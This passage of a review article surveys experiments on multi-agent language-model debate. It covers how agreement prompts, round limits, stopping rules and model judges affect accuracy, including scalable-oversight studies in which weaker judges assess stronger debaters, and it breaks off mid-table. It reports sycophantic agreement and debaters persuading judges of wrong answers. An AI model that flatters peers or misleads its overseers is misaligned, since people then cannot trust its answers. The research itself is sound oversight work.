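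In debates between two agents, agents changed their answers in only 4% to 5% of turns, and over a whole debate they kept their original answer in 92% to 97% of cases. One exchange in Qian's study shows how a hostile prompt can produce argument without changing an answer. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but attacked two of its reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

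Qian does not break down answer changes by tone, so these figures cannot show whether friendly instructions made agents switch more often. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing this, Qian took 300 points in existing debates between models from different developers and privately told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent, which did not see this instruction, responded with qualified disagreement in 76% of cases, compared with 26% in the original debates, but changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4%. After reading the opposing argument, Qwen lowered its rating of its own earlier explanation by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.50 in the original debates. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

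Expressed agreement was informative in one situation, when an agent strongly agreed with an objection it had received. The agent then usually changed its answer too. This happened in 55% of cases in the mixed pairs and in every case in the other two groups, but each figure is based on 20 cases or fewer.

Because the survey questions have no right answers, the study cannot show whether any tone improves accuracy. Agents may also be more willing to change their minds about a calculation, where an error can be demonstrated, than about an opinion.

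On factual questions, Yao and colleagues found a closer link between what agents wrote and what they answered. They had GPT-5-mini score how far each agent echoed its peers instead of reasoning independently. Across their CommonsenseQA debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. However, the two measures overlap because the researchers told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so a switch from right to wrong could itself raise the score.

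### Whether any wording wins

None of these wordings was best across all the tasks and models tested. Smit and colleagues' medical results favour more agreement, while those of Yao and colleagues mostly favour less, but the two studies started with different prompts. Multi-Persona began with a devil's advocate that had to disagree even with a right answer, and more agreement reduced the damage. Yao and colleagues began with ordinary agents, and results suffered most when they prompted those agents to be flatterers. In both cases, the harmful prompt determined whether the agent would agree before it had read the argument. This explanation is incomplete, since 90% agreement is also close to an extreme and was still the best setting for Multi-Persona on medical questions.

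The better of two prompts on one task can be the worse one on another, as happened with the arithmetic puzzles. Someone who knew that the models' first answers were usually wrong could ask for more disagreement, but finding that out requires questions with known answers that are similar to the test questions. The best level of agreement also depends on the model, since a level that suited GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not suit Mixtral. In debates between three agents, Yao and colleagues generally got better results by making Llama less agreeable, probably because it was already the more sycophantic of their two models.

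Most of these experiments also tried only one phrasing of each idea. Qian used one instruction for each tone, and Wynn and colleagues used one version of the payoff prompt. Different wording with the same meaning might have worked better or worse, so the failure of the payoff prompt does not show that telling agents to care about correctness never helps.

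## Experiments that change the number of rounds or let a debate stop early

In the earliest experiment on the length of a round-table debate, Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose with each round up to about the fourth, then levelled off. They counted the first answers as a round, so the fourth round was the third revision. Researchers who later varied the length with other models and tasks mostly found small gains, small losses or no clear change, although few of their debates closely resembled the original.

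### Early gains and the prompts behind them

How accuracy changed from round to round depended on the revision prompt. Du and colleagues plotted accuracy over the first four rounds for two wordings, which they call "short" and "long" after the length of debate each produced. With the long wording, which offered the other agents' opinions as additional advice, agents were slower to agree and to reach right answers, but their final consensus was more accurate. Du and colleagues think this wording made the agents more stubborn, and they describe the models as otherwise rather agreeable, perhaps because of their training to follow instructions.

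The effects of the prompt and the round limit are therefore hard to separate. If a wording makes agents converge slowly, its advantage appears only after more rounds. A researcher who compared the two wordings at a low limit could miss that advantage, and one who tested only the faster wording could conclude that extra rounds help very little.

To limit computation, Du and colleagues ran most of their other experiments with only two rounds. They also noticed that in longer debates, the models struggled to process the whole discussion and tended to respond only to the latest messages. They expected newer models, or summaries of the early rounds, to fix this.

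### Longer debates with newer models

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three Llama 3 agents discuss questions for one to ten rounds before voting. The questions came from StrategyQA and take several steps of reasoning to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They ran each length three times. A straight line fitted to the results slopes slightly downwards, but accuracy jumps between the ninth round and the tenth. If that jump is due to chance, chance could also explain much of the slight decline.

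These agents' memory held messages from at most two turns back, so by the tenth round it no longer included the opening arguments. The experiment therefore tested a long debate with a short memory, which differs somewhat from the case Du and colleagues hoped newer models would improve.

In Kaesberg and colleagues' default protocol, one agent drafts an answer and the others respond to it, so there are no independent first answers to count. They observed that the later agents often just polished the first draft. When they made every agent write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3% on average. When they also stopped the agents from conversing and showed them only the solutions from the previous turn, it rose by 7.4% over the default. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten, with three rounds each time, produced a slight upward trend. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore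 recommend adding agents before adding rounds.

The researchers also tested whether one more round could correct a wrong answer. After the debate, they showed agents the final solution and asked whether they wanted to change it. Agents challenged 75% of the wrong solutions the researchers had planted, but they were less willing to challenge the debate's own result if they could read the discussion that had produced it. On StrategyQA, showing them the discussion reduced challenges by 60%. Allowing challenges did not improve the results, and on the two reasoning benchmarks it made the answer worse in 3% of cases. An extra round seems to help little if agents mainly treat it as further support for what they have already agreed on.

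In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) reported each debater's accuracy at every debate length, as well as the final result. Two agents read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and decided whether the behaviour described was socially acceptable there. Each agent first answered alone, then the two exchanged feedback and answered again. Ki and colleagues call each exchange a round, so a one-round debate in their count is a two-round debate in Du and colleagues' count. If the agents still disagreed at the end, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, read the discussion and decided.

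| | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 debater | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 64.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemma-2 debater | 76.7% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Final answer | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

Final accuracy was highest after one round, but five rounds got only about five fewer stories right. The accuracy gap between the two debaters changed more, widening from 10.2 points after one round to 15.0 after five, which the final accuracy alone does not show. Llama lost 3.4 points, mainly because it fell into loops in which the discussion stopped progressing, while Gemma gained 1.4.

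The judge probably hid much of this. Gemma-2-27B scored 79.2% on the same stories without debate, and 80.1% when it reviewed its own answer, which is higher than the debate's score at any length. Repeated self-review also helped the two smaller models. Llama rose from 65.7% after one review to 68.9% after three, and the smaller Gemma from 72.5% to 74.6%, so extra steps were not harmful in themselves. Llama seems to have had trouble with the longer exchange, while the smaller Gemma still did better in debate than when reviewing its own answers.

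### Hard problems, easy problems and disputed problems

*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that longer debates help on hard problems and do little on easy ones. The evidence comes from optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest production schedule. The paper's system, Agora-Opt, has two teams, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3. Each team turns the problem into equations and code, and a standard solver computes the result. The teams debate only if their results differ by more than a set tolerance, and for at most three rounds, not counting their first solutions.

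On IndustryOR, a set of difficult industrial problems, accuracy rose from 71% to 74% over the second and third rounds. On NL4Opt, which is easier, it fell from 93.4% to 92.5% between the second round and the third. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents "over-think" simple problems and introduce errors into correct solutions. However, NL4Opt has 213 problems, so the drop represents only two of them. Over-thinking simple problems also does not explain the fluctuations or losses in later rounds on OPT-Principled, a set that Lin and colleagues built from challenging problems and on which GPT-4o alone scored 16%.

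Most of the apparent benefit came in the first round. On ComplexLP, a set of 111 harder linear programming problems, accuracy rose from 54.1% without debate to 79.3% after one round. But plain GPT-4o, without Agora-Opt's team structure or memory of past solutions, also scored 54.1%. With both, the GPT-4o team scored 79.3% and the DeepSeek team 78.4% before any debate, and the complete system scored 81.1%. If the curve starts from plain GPT-4o, debate itself added about two correct answers to the better team's score, and the rest of the rise came from other parts of the system.

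One problem shows how much can depend on the exact round limit. The teams had to buy two brands of paint at the lowest cost while meeting chemical requirements. The problem did not say whether they could buy part of a can. The intended answer used whole cans and cost $78.00, while allowing partial cans gave $68.06, a total that is impossible with whole cans.

| Team | First solution | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
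|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole cans | Fractions | Whole cans | Whole cans |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fractions | Whole cans | Fractions | Whole cans |

In the first round each team adopted the other's answer, so they still disagreed. They swapped again in the second round and agreed only in the third. A limit of one or two rounds would have ended this debate in disagreement, and the limit would have determined which team held the right answer. The teams could swap because they revised at the same time. If they had taken turns, the second team would have seen the first team's new answer before revising its own.

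Raising the limit in a system like this affects only the problems on which the teams still disagree. If they agree at once, even on a wrong answer, they never debate. On OPT-Principled, both teams started with a correct solution on 36% of problems, exactly one did on 30%, and neither did on 34%. The final system solved 70% of problems, which included all of those where both teams started out correct, 26 of the 30 percentage points where one did, and 8 of the 34 where neither did. Debate can therefore produce a correct answer when neither team starts with one, though here it usually did not.

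Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, used a similar design for a simpler task. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had to decide whether a passage supported the answer to a search query. One copy was assigned the opinion that the passage was relevant, and the other that it was not. The copies then criticised each other's positions and gave their own labels. The debate stopped as soon as the two labels matched. If they never matched, another language model decided. The assigned opinions do not count as a round.

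The test had 700 passages. Ban and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on relevant passages and the accuracy on irrelevant ones, so that the more common kind does not dominate the result.

| Maximum rounds | Irrelevant passages right | Relevant passages right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 95.7% | 93.2% |

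A second round improved accuracy considerably, but a third did not. Accuracy improved only on irrelevant passages, and it fell slightly on relevant ones with each added round. The extra rounds apparently made the agents, or the model that settled their disputes, more willing to reject a passage. The best limit would depend on which mistake matters more. Someone who wanted to miss as few relevant passages as possible would choose one round.

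### Debates that lose at several lengths

These experiments mostly compare debates of different lengths with each other. But in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing the length could make debate better than a single model. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The main baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a single model gets the instruction "Let's think step by step".

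Debate did significantly better in 16 of the 180 comparisons and significantly worse in 91, and the other 73 were ties. Society of Minds, Du and colleagues' procedure, won 5 of its 36 comparisons and lost 15. Multi-Persona, the method with the angel and the devil, won none and lost 28. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the number of rounds so that each method used about six model calls, which means some methods may not have run for as many rounds as their designers intended.

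They then tried two, three and four rounds, and separately three, six and nine agents, on a benchmark of each kind. Neither change did much to reverse the losses. Debate compared even less favourably with self-consistency, especially when both methods used a similar number of calls or tokens.

One exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, on which the debate method Society of Minds scored 75.4% with GPT-4o-mini, against 72.9% for chain-of-thought prompting and 74.0% for self-consistency. The prompts also complicate the comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when given only the question, 74.7% with Society of Minds, and 80.7% when told to think step by step, so whether debate appears to help depends on which single-model prompt it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts from each method's published code, and some of debate's losses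 may come from those prompts, in which case adding rounds would be a poor way to improve its scores.

Four of the five methods could also stop early, but they still lost more comparisons than they won, so the option to stop early was not enough to make debate competitive. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same method with and without early stopping, so their results don't show whether it helped.

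### Limits that the agents know about

Researchers can study the effect of debate length by running a separate debate for each length, or by running a single five-round debate and taking a vote after every round as if the debate had ended there. The single debate takes less compute and removes chance differences between runs. This method works if the agents do not know when the debate will end, because they then behave the same way in round two whether or not more rounds follow. Researchers can also shorten a finished debate by removing the rebuttals from the transcript before a judge reads it.

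The other way is to tell the agents the limit before they start, which could change the debate from the first message. With one turn instead of five, a debater has to use its best argument immediately and can't save an objection for later. An agent that knows it has the last word can make a claim that the others will have no chance to answer. In a round-table debate, agents might defend their answers for longer if they know there is plenty of time, or hurry to agree in the final round. Cutting a long transcript short would not show these effects, because the agents did not know that the debate would end there.

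Du and colleagues' revision prompts do not mention a round limit, and neither does the debate prompt that Lin and colleagues published, so their results come from agents that were not told the limit. In one version of Ki and colleagues' protocol, the last prompt tells the agent to "critically think and make your final decision", which indicates that the discussion is over, but too late for the agent to plan for it. These experiments do not show what agents would do if they were told the limit from the start.

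### Stopping when the agents agree

The simplest stopping rule ends the debate once enough agents agree. Kaesberg and colleagues compared several kinds of vote with three versions of this rule, which required agreement from more than half of the agents, more than 66% or all of them. Debates that ended by consensus took 1.42 rounds on average, and those that ended with a vote took 3.38. Most of that difference comes from the protocol, which did not let agents vote until after the third turn.

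The shorter consensus debates were about as accurate as the voting debates on StrategyQA (58.4% against 58.6%), and 1.3 to 4.9 points more accurate on three tests of knowledge. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, but this gap may be mostly due to formatting rather than longer discussion. It comes from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had trouble following the instructions for the consensus debates and the single-model baseline on this task. The 70-billion-parameter version followed them and showed no comparable gain from voting.

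Agreement is a useful signal to stop only if agents agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Ban and colleagues' design makes this more likely by assigning the agents opposing opinions. Two copies of a model that start with the same view may agree without examining anything, but if they start on opposite sides, at least one has to abandon its assigned position before they can agree. With a limit of two rounds, the agents agreed on 96.5% of the test passages, and their balanced accuracy on those was 95.2%. A single copy labelling every passage scored 73.9%.

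Ban and colleagues also tested whether agreement after a debate or one model's confidence was the better guide to which cases to give to a person. When the confidence-based method handed over 3.5% of cases, it scored 82.1% on the rest. It had to hand over half of all cases to score 96.3%. Agreement was a much better guide, but the debate also produced better labels to begin with, so the advantage does not come entirely from deciding when to stop.

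Agents can still agree on a wrong label, and a rule based on agreement cannot detect this. Ban and colleagues found that more rounds did not consistently reduce the share of false agreements. This would be expected if both agents share the same misunderstanding, since neither has a reason to question it.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A more formal approach is to decide in advance how often the debate may stop on a wrong answer. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for inspecting goods, does this by keeping a running total of the evidence. Each new observation adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is if one answer is right than if the other is. The test stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower bound. For an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the bounds are

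±ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ ±2.94.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and each agent is independently right 80% of the time. A vote for A then adds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the total, and a vote for B subtracts the same amount. Two votes for A bring the total to 2.77, just short of the bound, and a third brings it to 4.16. The test therefore stops when one answer is three votes ahead. If agents are right only 60% of the time, each vote changes the total by 0.41, and the test stops only when one answer is eight votes ahead.

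The designer has to estimate that accuracy beforehand. If the designer assumes 80% and the true figure is 60%, the test will still stop at a lead of three, but the leading answer will be wrong 23% of the time instead of 5%.

Another difficulty is that the agents' answers are not independent once they have read each other's. If one agent answers A and the other two copy it, the total again reaches 4.16, which would normally mean that A is right with a probability of about 98%. But the copies add no evidence, so the probability is still 80%. The same problem arises if the test counts an agent's vote again in each round where the agent only repeats itself.

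A designer can avoid some of this by treating the whole pattern of answers as a single observation. If all three agents in past debates agreed on a right answer four times as often as on a wrong one, their agreement would add 1.39 in total, not 1.39 for each agent. But that ratio has to come from debates with the same models, prompts and kind of question. A prompt that made the agents more agreeable would make unanimous answers more common and less informative, so the old ratio would no longer apply.

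*From Debate to Decision* produces its sets of answers with conformal prediction, which requires fewer assumptions about how agents influence each other. The designer runs the debate on questions with known answers and scores each right answer, for example by the share of agents supporting it. The designer then picks a cutoff that about 95% of those scores meet. On a new question, the method returns every answer whose score meets the cutoff. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, even if the agents copy each other, because they also did so in the debates used to pick the cutoff.

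Stopping a debate once only one answer is left in the set loses the 95% guarantee, because the choice of round then depends on the results. If the set has a 5% chance of leaving out the right answer in each of five rounds, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 25%. Lowering the error rate to 1% per round keeps the total within 5% but makes the sets larger and the debates longer. Another option is to choose a separate stopping rule in advance, such as unanimous agreement, apply it to the old questions as well, and calculate the cutoff from the scores at the round where each of those debates stopped.

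Even a correct guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so the error rate can be higher among those where the debate produced a single answer. Suppose the guarantee permits five errors in 100 questions, and that 60 questions end with one answer and 40 end with a set containing every option. Those 40 sets always contain the correct answer, so all five errors may fall among the 60 single answers. A user who acts only on single answers would then face an error rate of 8.3%.

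### When the debate ends without a decision

Any stopping rule needs a maximum number of rounds in case its condition is never met, and the designer has to decide how to settle any disagreements that remain at that point. In Ki and colleagues' study, this decision affected accuracy more than the number of rounds did. With one round of feedback between Llama and Gemma, final accuracy was 79.7% when the larger model settled disagreements and 71.4% when one of the two answers was picked at random, a difference of 8.3 points. By comparison, the final accuracies for one to five rounds were all within 1.2 points of each other. Always picking the right answer when either agent had it would have given 80.6% after one round.

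The relevance study had a similar result. When a language model decided the unresolved cases, balanced accuracy was 93.3% with a limit of two rounds and 93.2% with a limit of three. When people recruited online decided them instead, with the two-round limit, it was about 95%. On the difficult cases, these people's balanced accuracy was 92.0% when they could read the debate and 87.3% when they could not, so a debate that does not reach agreement can still help whoever has to decide.

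When a study introduces a stopping rule together with a new judge, it is hard to tell how much the stopping rule contributes. A fair comparison tests each change separately while holding the other fixed. A judge that is stronger than the debaters, like the one in Ki and colleagues' study, can make almost any stopping rule look adequate.

### The settings of a stopping rule

With a stopping rule, the designer doesn't have to fix the exact length of every debate but must choose other numbers. Lin and colleagues counted two results as agreeing if they were within 5% of each other. With a wider tolerance, some teams with different solutions would not have debated. Kaesberg and colleagues set the earliest vote at three turns and abandoned debates at five.

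A small difference in the agreement threshold can change how many agents must agree to end a debate. With three agents, a rule that requires more than 66% agreement lets two agents end the debate if it is applied literally, because two agents make up 66.7% of the group. The rule is then no stricter than a simple majority. A threshold of 67% would require all three agents to agree.

The form of the vote can also affect whether a debate reaches a decision. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, approval voting let each agent support any number of answers. The agents often approved every answer, and 59% of the debates reached the five-turn limit without a decision. With one vote per agent, most debates on MMLU ended at the first vote.

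If a rule usually stops debates after one or two rounds, a fixed limit of one or two rounds may do about as well, with fewer settings to choose. Ban and colleagues' agents nearly always agreed within two rounds, and Ki and colleagues made one exchange of feedback their standard length after finding no reliable gain from more. A stopping rule is more useful when debates vary widely in the length they need, as with the paint problem, and when the signal to stop distinguishes a settled question from one the agents have merely stopped arguing about.

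## Experiments with model judges

In judged debate, researchers must also choose a judge and decide what instructions to give it. They often use a language model as the judge because it costs less than a person and can judge the same transcript again under different instructions.

### Judges that cannot see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy defended one answer. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked the quotes that matched the text. Each debate had three rounds, in which both debaters wrote at the same time. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% when they saw only the question. A judge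 with the whole story scored 92.5%.

Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies of one to six rounds on 400 questions. The judges did best after one or two rounds of debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while the accuracy of the stronger GPT-4-Turbo stayed roughly the same. Judges became more accurate with longer consultancies, perhaps because they could question the consultant more often. A higher round limit thus reduced debate's lead over consultancy. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments, since a debater needs that many to criticise its opponent and then answer the opponent's criticism.

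It is unclear why longer debates did not help. Khan and colleagues suspect that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time because the debater with the right answer often picks poor quotes. But they also had GPT-4-Turbo rate candidate arguments during the debates, and its ratings of the wrong side's arguments fell from round to round.

Judge accuracy depended more on what the debaters could write than on the number of rounds. Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and much more accurate when debaters could only quote. Khan and colleagues allowed both because that is more natural for human readers. They also limited each debater to 150 words per argument and each consultant to 300, so that debate and consultancy transcripts had the same total length. Without a limit, they could not tell whether a new debater prompt produced better arguments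 or only longer ones, which GPT-4-Turbo tended to favour.

Telling GPT-4-Turbo to reason before each verdict and taking the majority of three verdicts raised its accuracy as a judge by about four points after debate but slightly lowered it after consultancy. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few solved examples raised its accuracy on debates by about six points, but doing the same for GPT-3.5-Turbo did not help.

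### Judges with the same information as the debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. On three tasks, the judge again could not see a source text. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and most of the judges were weaker models.

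Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the results were less favourable when Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the judge answering alone. The table leaves out the image questions, where the difference was not significant.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, text hidden | Debate against answering alone, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
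| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Even debate's lead over consultancy depended on how the experimenters assigned the sides. The standard consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Kenton and colleagues therefore selected the transcripts in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task. In this comparison, judges on the hidden-text tasks were more accurate after consultancy than after debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate's one clear advantage was that judges were much more likely to reject the chosen answer when it was wrong.

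Most other changes to the protocol had little effect. Cutting debate and consultancy from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting the debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously. Giving the judge six solved examples did not significantly help either. Telling the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy, possibly because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

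The two studies also handled the order of the answers differently. Khan and colleagues had every debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because their judges favoured certain positions. Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of bias, but they had already randomised which answer came first, and swapping the order did not change average accuracy. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the right answer first when they used only one order, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked more accurate than it was.

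These tests varied one setting at a time, so they could not show whether the effect of one setting depended on another.

### A mostly negative result

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. They tested programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged copies of Qwen3-8B. Showing the judge the proposed solutions without any arguments usually worked at least as well as debate or consultancy.

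The largest problem appeared when two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a program. The judge endorsed 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako thought that the judge was too credulous and that it assumed one of two confident debaters had to be right. In a later paper, they instead blamed errors in the benchmark's specifications and tests. If a test wrongly fails a correct program, a judge that endorses the program appears to have made a mistake.

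Debate's single win over consultancy depended on how the debaters chose their speeches. On the puzzles, with one GPT-5-mini proposer and a critic, debate scored 72.6% and consultancy 78.0% when each speaker wrote one version of its speech. When each wrote four versions and used the highest-scoring one, debate scored 80.1% and consultancy 75.0%.

### Replacing the opponent with a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, obtained better results with other models and harder problems. In their format, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and gives an opening statement that agrees or disagrees. Both then write speeches in two rounds, without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The two rounds do not include the solution or the critic's opening statement.

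The critic may agree with the proposer, so the format does not force either model to defend an answer it considers wrong. In the matching consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. This makes the comparison fairer than one with the standard consultant. The comparison also tests something slightly different from the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

The code task had 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a correct program must pass hidden tests. The logic task had 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC-AGI, where the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. In each of the five pairings, the judge was a weaker model from the same developer as the debaters.

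| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (macro-F1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +0.140 | +0.105 to +0.178 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +0.140 | +0.061 to +0.227 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +0.157 | +0.062 to +0.258 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +0.014 | −0.009 to +0.037 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.002 | −0.034 to +0.031 |

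Debate helped in the first three pairings. It had no clear effect in the last two, though a gain there of less than about three to five points could have gone undetected.

The leads are differences in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. For each of the two classes, the F1 score is

F1 = 2h / (2h + e),

where h is the number of solutions in that class that the judge labels correctly and e is the total number of errors it makes in both classes. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The next table works this out for the first pairing, using the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report and the 73.7% of solutions that were correct.

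| Per 100 solutions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, judge accepts | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| Correct, judge rejects | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Wrong, judge accepts | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Wrong, judge rejects | 10.3 | 17.6 |
| F1 for correct solutions | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for wrong solutions | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Nearly all of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. Accuracy rose 7.4 points, from 80.5% to 87.9%, which is about half the gain in macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues preferred macro-F1 because a judge that accepts everything would be right 74% of the time here but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

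Macro-F1 is also biased, because a judge can score higher just by accepting fewer solutions when most of them are correct. This bias explains very little of the result, since a judge that accepted solutions at random would score about 0.49 at the real judge's acceptance rate in consultancy and 0.50 at its rate in debate.

### Changing the judge and its prompt together

Elasky and colleagues then tested whether the lead in the first pairing depended on the judge's size and prompt. The original prompt gave the judge four instructions that the simpler one left out: trace an example through the program, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards accepting it when in doubt. They tried both prompts with the original judge, Qwen3.5-35B, and with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. All four combinations used the same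 solutions and speeches, so only the verdicts could differ.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (not significant) |

Simplifying the prompt reduced debate's lead by 0.140 − 0.073 = 0.067 with the smaller judge, but by only 0.033 − 0.019 = 0.014 with the larger one. The difference between these reductions is the interaction:

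0.067 − 0.014 = 0.053.

If the effects of the two changes had been additive, making both would have reduced debate's lead over consultancy by 0.174 (0.067 from the prompt and 0.107 from the judge), leaving debate behind by 0.034. Debate actually led by 0.019 with both changes, so adding the separately measured effects would have given the wrong sign.

The size of the interaction, 0.053, is uncertain. If the four leads were independent, their intervals would imply a standard error of about 0.03, which would put the interaction a little less than two standard errors from zero. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the same problems appear in all four combinations.

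### Why the lead shrank

Debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four combinations. Its lead over consultancy shrank because consultancy improved. With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt raised consultancy's score by 0.082 and debate's by 0.014. The original prompt had therefore made debate look better by lowering the score of consultancy, its baseline.

Elasky and colleagues had expected the simpler prompt to help debate. They had noticed debates in which the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program was sound, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that didn't exist. In one case, the judge claimed that a line of code would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above it prevented this. The instruction to verify the program independently seemed to encourage such errors. But removing it, along with the other three instructions, helped mainly when there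 was no critic.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that the original prompt made the smaller judge too ready to overrule correct solutions when it heard only one side. This can explain only part of the improvement, because 82% of the judge's errors in consultancy under the original prompt were acceptances of wrong solutions. Eliminating every rejection of a correct solution would have raised macro-F1 only to about 0.73. With the simpler prompt it reached 0.774, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong solutions. The original prompt's instructions to find a specific failing input and to lean towards accepting the program may have kept the judge from rejecting programs it had good reason to doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed all four instructions at once, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment which of them mattered.

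The debate score probably stays steady because it depends on the critic's accuracy. Based on how often the critic's stances were right and wrong, its own verdicts would have a macro-F1 of about 0.86, slightly above the debate score in every combination. A judge that mostly adopted the critic's verdict would score about the same whatever its size or prompt. In consultancy, the judge has no critic's verdict to adopt, so its ability and instructions matter more.

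This may also explain why a stronger judge had the opposite effect in the study by Khan and colleagues. Their stronger judges gained a lot from debate and little from consultancy, because even a capable judge cannot check a consultant's claims without seeing the story. Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem, so a stronger judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

### How far the result holds with another prompt

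For the first pairing, Elasky and colleagues treat 0.073 as the estimate that is robust to the prompt. It is more conservative than 0.140, but it comes from only one alternative prompt, and another prompt could change the lead again.

With the gpt-oss pairing, the simpler prompt lowered the scores from 0.777 to 0.753 for consultancy and from 0.787 to 0.732 for debate. Part of the drop may be a formatting problem, because the share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The longer prompt had apparently helped this judge format its verdicts. Debate did not score significantly higher than consultancy with either prompt.

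The researchers did not rerun the Gemini pairing, the Opus pairing, or the pairing of Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, so two of the three positive results rest on a single judge prompt. Those two results came from a different task with its own prompts, so the reduction seen on code may not apply to them. But a weakened baseline could also account for part of their leads of 0.140 and 0.157.

Extra computation does not seem to explain debate's lead on code. In a preliminary test, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that independently wrote and defended a solution. This raised consultancy's score in the first pairing from 0.695 to 0.717, not a significant gain, and lowered it in the smaller Qwen pairing from 0.694 to 0.638. They have not yet run a compute-matched baseline for the logic puzzles.

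### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues measured what the two rounds of speeches contributed by also having the judge decide after reading only the solution and the critic's opening. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. In the first pairing, the speeches changed 36 of 976 verdicts, and accuracy was slightly higher without them.

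| Debaters | Same verdict without rebuttals | Speeches turned rejection into acceptance | Speeches turned acceptance into rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
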